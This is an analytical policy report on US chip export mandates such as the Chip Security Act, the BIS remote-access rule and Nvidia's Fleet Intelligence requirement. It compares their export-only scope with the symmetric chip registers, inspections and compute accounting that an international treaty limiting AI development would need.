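# Export-only chip mandates and reciprocal obligations in an AI treaty

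## Chip export controls and treaty verification

Governments use export controls on artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to decide which foreign buyers may receive the processors that run modern AI. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and several other countries since 2022. Congress is now negotiating an export-only mandate, which would require some means of detecting diversion on chips sent abroad but exempt chips in the United States. Researchers have proposed using much the same technology to verify compliance with an international treaty limiting AI development. Such a treaty would have to cover American data centres as well as Chinese ones.

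### Chips and data centres

An AI chip is a processor designed to do a huge number of simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. A laptop's processor is more versatile but much slower at this kind of work. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann described the industry's move towards specialised processors in *AI Chips*, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and analysts often convert other chips into equivalents of its H100 model. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field.

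Training a large AI system means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve, and the arithmetic this involves requires many chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a single H100 nearly 8,000 years, while a hundred thousand working together would finish in about a month. The chips exchange results constantly, so they usually sit close together in a data centre, a building that supplies the large amounts of electricity and cooling they need.

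People who want to regulate AI often start with chips because the hardware is bulky. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but not a hall full of processors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that an outsider can detect computing power, measure it and, if necessary, withhold it. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

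### How American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover mainly commercial goods, including many with possible military uses. A seller may need a licence from BIS for a particular transaction. According to BIS, this depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use.

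The regulations apply to more than the first shipment out of the country. *Get Ready Here They Come*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that a re-export moves an item between two foreign countries. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If a cloud company in Malaysia buys American chips, the purchase is an export. If the company then sells the chips to a firm in Indonesia, that sale is a re-export, and if it sells them to another firm in Malaysia, that sale is an in-country transfer. An ordinary sale between two companies in Virginia falls into none of these categories and needs no export licence. Any duty that Congress attaches to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers will therefore not cover chips that stay in the United States.

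BIS's trouble begins after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a September 2026 paper by independent researcher Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the supply chain. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server manufacturers, and others through distributors who supply a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does later unless the company knows of a plan to divert the chips. The foreign reseller remains liable under American law, but following its records abroad usually requires another government's cooperation.

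Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. Only the bottom of that range rests on documented cases; the rest is a statistical estimate of what investigators missed. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), says BIS looks for diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. None of these gives the agency a routine way to locate a particular chip.

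### How a location check works

Location verification would supply that. The most developed version relies on signal travel time, an idea Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

The manufacturer first gives each chip a unique secret key, held in a protected part of the processor. Someone keeps a register of where each chip ought to be. A "landmark" server at a known, trusted site then sends the chip a fresh message, and the chip uses its key to sign a reply that no other chip could produce. The server checks the signature, which establishes identity, and notes how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the elapsed time sets a maximum distance:

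distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so if a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most about 3,000 km and the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because it holds whatever the signal passes through.

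If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They cannot conclude that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta lie inside the same circle around the server. Replies to servers in other cities give further circles, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

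*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) states that a fast reply is evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply is not, by itself, evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden region. Signals take indirect routes and wait in queues, so a reply after 40 milliseconds, which would allow a distance of 6,000 km, could still come from a nearby chip on a busy network. Precision therefore depends on having landmarks close by. In the paper's trials, the method placed one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

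Satellite positioning would be more exact, but its signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls and are not secure enough for enforcement. The timing method's coarseness also benefits the chip's owner. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the exchange would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

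A check of this kind is verification rather than enforcement, because it produces a report that an official can act on. A chip that shut itself down outside an approved country would enforce the rule, but it would need more extensive changes to its hardware or built-in software. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location verification based on signal delay, and Avellar and Grunewald expect it to appear first on the company's Blackwell chips.

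### Where, who and what for

Even a perfect location check does not establish who is using a chip or for what purpose. The owner can keep the chip in the building named on its licence and rent it over the internet to someone the American government would never have approved. Avellar and Grunewald therefore distinguish three questions: where a chip is, who acquires or has access to it, and what that person does with it.

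Physical inspections and signal timing help establish where chips are. The main tool for identifying who uses them is a stricter form of the "know your customer" checks used in banking, in which the exporter searches corporate filings for hidden links to companies on government restriction lists. These checks screen buyers before a sale but provide no monitoring afterwards.

Verifying how chips are used is harder. An auditor can compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, or use a cloud provider's records to work out how much computing each customer consumed. That amount is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed in actual use and the time in seconds. A customer who runs 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed for 30 days has used about 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could use that figure to check whether the customer had stayed under a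 cap on computing, but not to tell whether the work was drug discovery or weapons research.

The paper rates each method by how reliably it would expose a violation. It rates on-site inspection and signal timing "high", customer checks and audits of cloud records "medium", and the comparison with a customer's line of business "low". These ratings are judgements, not test results, but the order is plausible. It matters for a treaty because the evidence is best on where a chip is, while a limit on AI development depends largely on what the chip is doing.

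### Cost and reliability

Published cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald put the new firmware (the software built into the chip) at under $1 million, and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Both cite Brass and Aarne, so the survey's lower figure may leave out part of the server network. The difference hardly affects the decision, because $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each.

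CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen were more guarded in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), concluding that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal timing met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in these simulations.

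That result strongly supports choosing this method over the others, but it is weak evidence of how much smuggling the method would stop. Feldgoise called the deterrent effect unknowable, and the report says the method's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. Some of these concern coverage, since timing gives no information until someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. The method also depends on a secure enclave, a protected area of the chip that holds the key, and not every export-controlled chip has one, as the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) notes in a critical reading of the CSET report. R Street also reports CSET's range for the size of the network, 39 to 500 landmark servers, and its preference for a firmware update over new hardware. New hardware would be more secure but would do nothing for chips already in use.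 Those chips' share of total capacity shrinks quickly, though. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies that around 70 per cent of it is less than a year old at any time.

Because of these doubts, CSET advises regulators to let companies try different methods before BIS settles on any, make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, and have an independent, BIS-certified operator run the servers. A suspicious reading would prompt a physical inspection. This advice reflects what the technology can do better than Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating does, because it treats a location check as a tip for investigators, not as proof.

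### Diversion and mutual assurance

A tip can be enough for export control, because one government writes the rule, arranges the checks and reads the results, and it wants to learn whether a private buyer has passed chips to someone barred from having them. Verification between states has a wider purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists detecting and deterring violations, which are also aims of export control, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate their own compliance. Export control lacks that last function because the controlling state (the one whose law restricts the chips) is not trying to reassure anybody about itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) bases its hopes for cooperation on this function, arguing that confidence in mutual compliance would give countries more reason to agree on safety standards.

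Export enforcement and treaty verification can use some of the same tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes signal timing among the methods a treaty could use, though it notes the method's "relatively low precision", and Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. But a treaty partner needs to know more than where chips are. If an American company's chips are in Virginia, their location is not in doubt, and Chinese officials would want to know what the chips were computing. They would have little reason to believe a reading from an American chip running American firmware, sent to a server whose operator answers to BIS.

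For rivals in that position, the UN board's scientists call for hardware that can detect tampering and that several countries audit for hidden backdoors. Optimistic experts estimate that hardware verification good enough to satisfy states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The cost of treaty verification can't be inferred from the modest sums needed for export checks.

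The reciprocity gap is the difference between the checks that a state controlling chip exports imposes abroad and those it accepts at home. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would write this gap into law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which applies the bill's requirement to chips that move "to or within a foreign country". A treaty would have to close much of the gap through symmetric obligations, which bind every party's own facilities under the same rule. This raises the questions of whether American companies, legislators and armed forces would submit to the kind of inspection they ask of foreigners, and whether other governments, above all China's, would open their own data centres under a treaty after living with one-way checks.

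## Which chips the American mandates cover

Three American measures deal with where advanced AI chips go abroad and who uses them there. The Chip Security Act is still a bill. A BIS rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, and on 30 November Nvidia announced its own software requirement for foreign cloud companies. All three largely leave out American data centres, but for different reasons, which affect how hard it would be to extend the checks to the United States.

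### The export trigger

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and offered a much revised version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a chip security mechanism on any covered product exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". This is a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds.

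The amendment covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It identifies them by their codes on BIS's control list, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers, and also covers anything "functionally equivalent". It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products not designed or marketed for data centres.

A chip comes under the Act because of its movement or a change in its user, regardless of its design or its owner's nationality. An American company that moves its own servers from Virginia to Malaysia is exporting them, so the requirement applies. It does not apply to a Malaysian company that buys the same servers for a site in Virginia, because nothing is exported. This is true even though TSMC probably made the chips in Taiwan, since bringing them into the United States is an import.

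The wording is less clear about chips already in use when the rule takes effect. The 2025 drafts called for a mechanism "before" export, so the rule would not have applied to a chip already in Malaysia until its owner moved or resold it. The June 2026 text drops that word from the main requirement. Commerce might argue that the new wording covers chips exported years ago, and their owners would surely reply that it covers only future shipments. The clause on later improvements is clearer, because it allows the Secretary, after further study, to require stronger mechanisms "at the time the product is exported".

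The one-year deadline also binds the Secretary less than it appears to, because the final rule has to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the Secretary's own report to Congress. A cautious report would therefore lead to a less demanding rule. The committee version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, had the stronger phrase "to the maximum extent practicable". The Secretary would have 210 days to study the options and report, and 270 days to propose regulations. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in late September and the final rule at the end of the year.

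The report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on products that carry the mechanisms, so a country that accepted the checks might find it easier to buy chips.

### What counts as a mechanism

The amendment lists several ways to satisfy the requirement. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Another is "ping-based" location verification, which times signals through a trusted landmark server. A company may instead periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for. The Secretary can also approve any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

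These are alternatives. As Rehman points out, Commerce decides which one to require, so the Act could come into force without adding a location check to any chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, and that a smuggler with advance warning can move the evidence. Rehman is right that the word does not require surprise visits, though it does allow Commerce to order them.

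The attestation route is designed around American companies. A company headquartered in the United States, or a subsidiary of one, may attest for its own chips if it can verifiably certify that it keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of them and handles their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might therefore comply by certification alone, without new software or an inspector.

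Huizenga's 2025 drafts offered this route only to American companies and their subsidiaries. The June 2026 version adds "an entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable", which could be foreign. But the condition about continuous control still refers only to the American entity, so it is unclear whether a trusted Malaysian company could attest for chips that it alone controls. Commerce would probably have to settle this in its regulations.

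The Secretary may also require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", in light of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Commerce could ask a Malaysian cloud company for signal timing as well as inspections, and accept a signed statement from the American company next door. There are good reasons to treat owners differently, because a large public company with its own staff on site is less likely to smuggle chips than an unknown reseller. But the clause would allow a second asymmetry, between American and foreign owners in the same foreign city, in addition to the one between chips at home and chips abroad.

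Local law may complicate the choice, because some countries restrict data transfers across their borders and a chip that reports to a foreign server could conflict with those restrictions. The amendment directs Commerce to explain how its rules would work in those countries and to be flexible where their laws call for it.

### The chip record and the waiver

A separate provision lets the Secretary check the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it. With this power, BIS could become the single responsible body that CSET's researchers recommended. To compile the record, the Secretary may demand information from anyone who helps to design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export the chips.

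That power to demand information covers only chips going to a foreign country. BIS could use this power to learn about who runs processors in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Virginia. The Secretary "may" keep the record but does not have to. A company that breaks the rules would face the same penalties as for any other breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's licensing powers.

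The Secretary could waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with competing foreign chips that carry no such checks. All three findings are required, so lost sales alone would not be enough. Commerce would also have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. The waiver is meant for a market in which buyers are turning to unmonitored foreign chips, where it could exempt every exported American chip from the checks.

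### What the rules of construction do

The domestic exclusion appears in a list of six rules of construction, which tell courts and officials how not to read a law. Nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to apply its requirements to covered products in the United States. Nor does it direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, which disables the chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it from working outside an approved area. The same goes for anything that would "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity and for location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The requirement also doesn't cover companies such as TSMC, which make chips that others design, or exports of products not meant for AI data centres. The remaining rule preserves the government's other enforcement powers.

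Because these clauses use the phrase "to direct", they establish that the Act does not require Commerce to put kill switches in exported chips, without forbidding it to do so. Whether Commerce may do so depends on the powers it already has under export law. The clauses do limit the mandate to verification rather than enforcement.

For chips in the United States, the difference between a missing duty and a ban matters little in practice. A government department needs statutory authority to act, and every duty the section places on companies depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad. If Congress deleted only the domestic exclusion, a chip that stayed in Virginia would still be outside the Act. To cover it, Congress would have to write a new trigger, perhaps the chip's sale or installation, or Commerce would have to find authority in another law.

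### How the domestic exclusion entered the bill

The original bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), had no rules of construction. It gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips and did not mention domestic ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, extended the deadline to a year and added four rules of construction, covering kill switches and geofencing, hardware-based location checks, chip fabricators, and products for other markets. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft dated 29 August 2025, had the same four. The June 2026 text has six, and one of the two new rules is the domestic exclusion.

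The exclusion was therefore added between 29 August 2025 and 28 June 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill during that period, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

A loosely worded sentence in the August 2025 draft may explain the exclusion. The May 2025 bill required improved mechanisms on products before their export. The August draft told Commerce to require "any covered integrated circuit product" to incorporate the improvements, and left out the words about export. In context, the sentence still meant exported chips, because it referred back to the mechanisms that exporters already had to use, but on its own it could have covered every advanced chip that Nvidia sold. The June 2026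 text restores the reference to export and adds the exclusion, both of which rule out the broader reading. This is an inference from the drafting, and a general wish to reassure American chip owners would explain the change just as well.

Another edit removed more of what a treaty could have used. The May 2025 bill ordered studies of "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and of ways to alter the functioning of illegally acquired chips. Neither study appears in the August draft or the June 2026 text. The exclusion confirmed a limit that had been there from the start, but without the workload study, the bill no longer required the government to investigate the harder problem of how chips are used.

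The aim of the basic requirement also changed. All the 2025 versions called for mechanisms that verify a chip's location. The June 2026 version calls for mechanisms that verify whether anyone has diverted the chip to a destination of concern, which a stock count can do without locating anything electronically. The rule about hardware, by contrast, became less restrictive. It covered any "hardware-based" location check in 2025, but only checks that need physical changes in June 2026. Commerce could therefore be obliged to require a check that relies on a secure enclave already built into the chip.

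The May 2025 bill would have required licence holders to tell BIS promptly of credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 text, the final rule "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but does not have to. Rehman suspects that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines.

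### Where the bill stands

In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported a move in mid-July to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the defence bill, over China's objections. An amendment offered to a bill is not necessarily adopted. The House passed its version of the bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

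On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. All three now have a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

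As of 4 December, the combined text had not been published but was expected within days, so it was not yet clear whether the domestic exclusion would survive word for word. The export-only scope will very probably survive. Faisal describes the measure as covering chips shipped abroad, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Neither description suggests that negotiators have considered covering chips that stay in the country.

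### The remote-access rule

A location check cannot detect a customer who rents a chip over the internet. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment directs Commerce to study ways to detect whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

BIS dealt with remote use in a separate interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", announced on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

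In BIS's chip controls, a processor's points are its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it roughly 15,800 points. On that scale, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is a small cluster by current standards. It would need more than ten years for the training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier.

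The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in those countries.

The rule does not appear to reach data centres inside the United States. BIS says its purpose is to prevent evasion through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", and Faisal describes the licence requirement as applying to overseas facilities. A rule's legal scope can differ from its stated purpose, so this conclusion is less certain than the one about the Chip Security Act. If it is right, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia puts its supplier over the threshold, but the same rental in Virginia does not. The risk of misuse alone hardly justifies this difference,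 since the customer gets the same computing either way. One practical reason for it is that American authorities can inspect or subpoena a company in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia.

BIS may also need explicit statutory authority for the remote-access rules. Martin reports that Nvidia urged Congress to provide it, and the AI Overwatch Act contains language on the subject.

### Nvidia's own requirement

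Nvidia can set requirements for foreign data centres without waiting for Congress, because it decides who gets its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced an expansion of its compliance programmes to strengthen oversight of how customers worldwide buy, deploy and access its technology. Martin reports that, as part of this, Nvidia plans to require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies, most of them fairly new, that buy AI chips and rent out the computing.

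Fleet Intelligence is free software that dates from 2025. Nvidia has promoted it as a way for customers to see all their processors, monitor their condition and verify their integrity cryptographically. For export compliance, its useful function is confirming a chip's identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software does this with data from the servers and with communication delays. The delay method relies on the same physical principle as the landmark servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

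Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. This shows that it can run at scale, but is poor evidence that it catches smugglers, because most owners who have installed it so far have no reason to avoid it. Its coverage is also well below the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, but promises to keep checking chips in person at customers' sites.

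The requirement seems to extend earlier practice. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* refers to a report that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia could also use its commercial power to make American customers agree by contract to checks that no export law could impose. Faisal's article on customer lists relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now makes neoclouds name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. He does not describe that demand as limited to foreign companies. Nvidia declined to comment, and its motives may be commercial as well as legal, since chips are scarce and it wants to know who will use them.

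### One chip in four places

If Congress enacted the June 2026 text unchanged and Nvidia's requirement were in force, the same Blackwell chip would face different checks depending on where it was and who owned it.

| Location | Chip Security Act | Remote-access rule | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial site in Virginia | No mechanism needed | Apparently does not apply | Optional |
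| American-owned site in Malaysia | Mechanism needed; owner's attestation may be enough | Applies | Probably optional |
| Malaysian-owned site in Malaysia | Mechanism needed; Commerce may insist on a stricter one | Applies | Compulsory if the owner is a neocloud |
| Pentagon facility in the United States | No mechanism needed | Apparently does not apply | Optional |

The two Malaysian sites both need an export licence for the chip, and a further licence if they supply enough computing to Chinese companies. But under the Act, the American owner can offer to attest, while the Malaysian owner may have to accept inspections or signal timing. Nvidia's policy probably also treats the two sites differently. Martin refers to "non-U.S. neocloud providers", which suggests that the policy depends on a company's nationality, but EconoTimes refers to providers "outside the United States", which could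 also cover an American company's foreign site.

At the Pentagon facility, the chip is exempt because it is in the United States. The June 2026 text contains no exemption for military or intelligence use, so if the Pentagon shipped the chip to an American base in Germany, on a plain reading the requirement would apply because the chip would be going to a foreign country. Commerce could make the burden very light by varying the mechanism "by party" and accepting the Pentagon's own attestation as that of a reliable entity. The drafters did not need to decide how much military computing to exempt, because limiting the mandate to exports had already exempted most of it.

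Whether a chip is covered can change at any time if the chip moves. If the company in Virginia sold its used chip to a buyer in Malaysia, the chip would need a mechanism, and a later resale within Malaysia would trigger the requirement again.

### Legal scope and technical presence

An exempt chip in Virginia may still be the same model as a covered chip in Malaysia, with the same secure enclave and firmware. Nvidia has good reason to keep them identical, since a separate export version would complicate production and a chip sold at home this year may go abroad in three years. In promotional material that Martin quotes, Nvidia calls Fleet Intelligence "deployment-agnostic", and an American owner who wants to monitor a large stock of processors can install it today.

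The Act may encourage this overlap. Its rule against directing Commerce to require physical changes favours software and firmware, which a manufacturer can distribute to every chip of a given model. The June 2026 text also directs Commerce to develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of chip security mechanisms, without limiting them to exports. The domestic exclusion refers to "requirements or regulations", so it would not obviously stop Commerce from rewarding companies that put the mechanisms in all their chips.

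The effect on domestic chips depends on the mechanism Commerce picks. If most exporters comply through audits and attestations, the hardware will gain no new feature, at home or abroad. If signal timing becomes the norm, many chips in American data centres will probably be able to respond to a landmark server, although no law will require them to do so. Using that ability would still require a legal duty to respond, a register of where the domestic chips belong, enough landmark servers near American data centres, and a decision about who receives the results.

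## What equal treaty obligations would require

The obligations in a treaty limiting AI development would have to cover the chips in Virginia that the Chip Security Act does not. Researchers have published several drafts of such a treaty, along with studies of how governments could check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compares eight of these proposals. They differ greatly in how much computing they would allow, but most rely on a register of chips, inspectors who can enter data centres, and some way of checking what the chips compute.

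### Limits on computing

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits. The strictest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training (further training that refines an existing model) above 10²³ operations. Monitoring would begin at 10²² operations for a training run and at the equivalent of 16 H100s for a group of chips.

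Koopmanschap and Barten compare these figures with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations in training; 10²³ in post-training | 10²² operations; 16 H100s |
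| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ operations; 10¹⁹ per second | 10²⁵ operations; 10¹⁷ per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ operations; 10²⁰ per second | 10²⁵ operations; 10¹⁸ per second |

The limits on operations per second cap how fast a computing cluster may be, however its owner uses it. If chips are counted at their peak speed, *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters of more than about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would forbid clusters of more than about 100,000.

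The compute limits in the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, so they would affect different groups. The cloud customer in the earlier example, with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach MIRI's limit in about a month but take nearly 80 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's treaty would therefore restrict universities and small firms as well as the leading laboratories. Its monitoring would cover even smaller users, because 16 H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers and can perform 10²² operations in about 18 days.

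### Declared sites and registered chips

Each party would begin by declaring its AI data centres and the chips inside them. International inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start this immediately, because it requires physical access but no new technology. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a site it finds suspicious.

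The register would cover much more than the record of exported chips that the Chip Security Act would permit. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on a proposed security device for AI chips, suggests also registering data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories. Inspectors would visit randomly selected data centres to look for unregistered clusters, and randomly selected factories to look for production lines making unregistered chips. Because the register would show who holds each chip, other governments would also know whom to blame if its owner broke the rules.

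Of the eight drafts, only MIRI's would gather chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors could not tell what certain chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and keep proving that they were off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for chips that inspectors know about, since in the worst case someone could cut the power to the whole building.

They are also fairly confident that new chips could be tracked, because production depends on a few companies. TSMC dominates AI chip manufacturing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip before anyone could hide it.

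Undeclared chips that a party already has are much harder to find. Satellites can pick out a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but none of the four below that level. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

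A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be about 600 times larger than MIRI's monitoring threshold and could exceed MIRI's training limit in less than three days. A treaty with such low limits would therefore depend on sales records, whistleblowers and spies for evidence of undeclared sites. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ operations could tolerate much larger gaps in detection, since the same site would need almost eight years to exceed it.

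### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would still need to establish what the chips at the declared sites were computing. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator logs the work each chip has done. The inspectors check the log and add up the chip-hours not accounted for. If these are too few for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it complied.

The limit determines how complete that log must be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so under a limit of that size the operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent of its chips' time. The requirement is actually stricter, because an operator could spread a prohibited run over several months. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the operator could leave the whole month unexplained, because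 the data centre could not reach the limit in that time.

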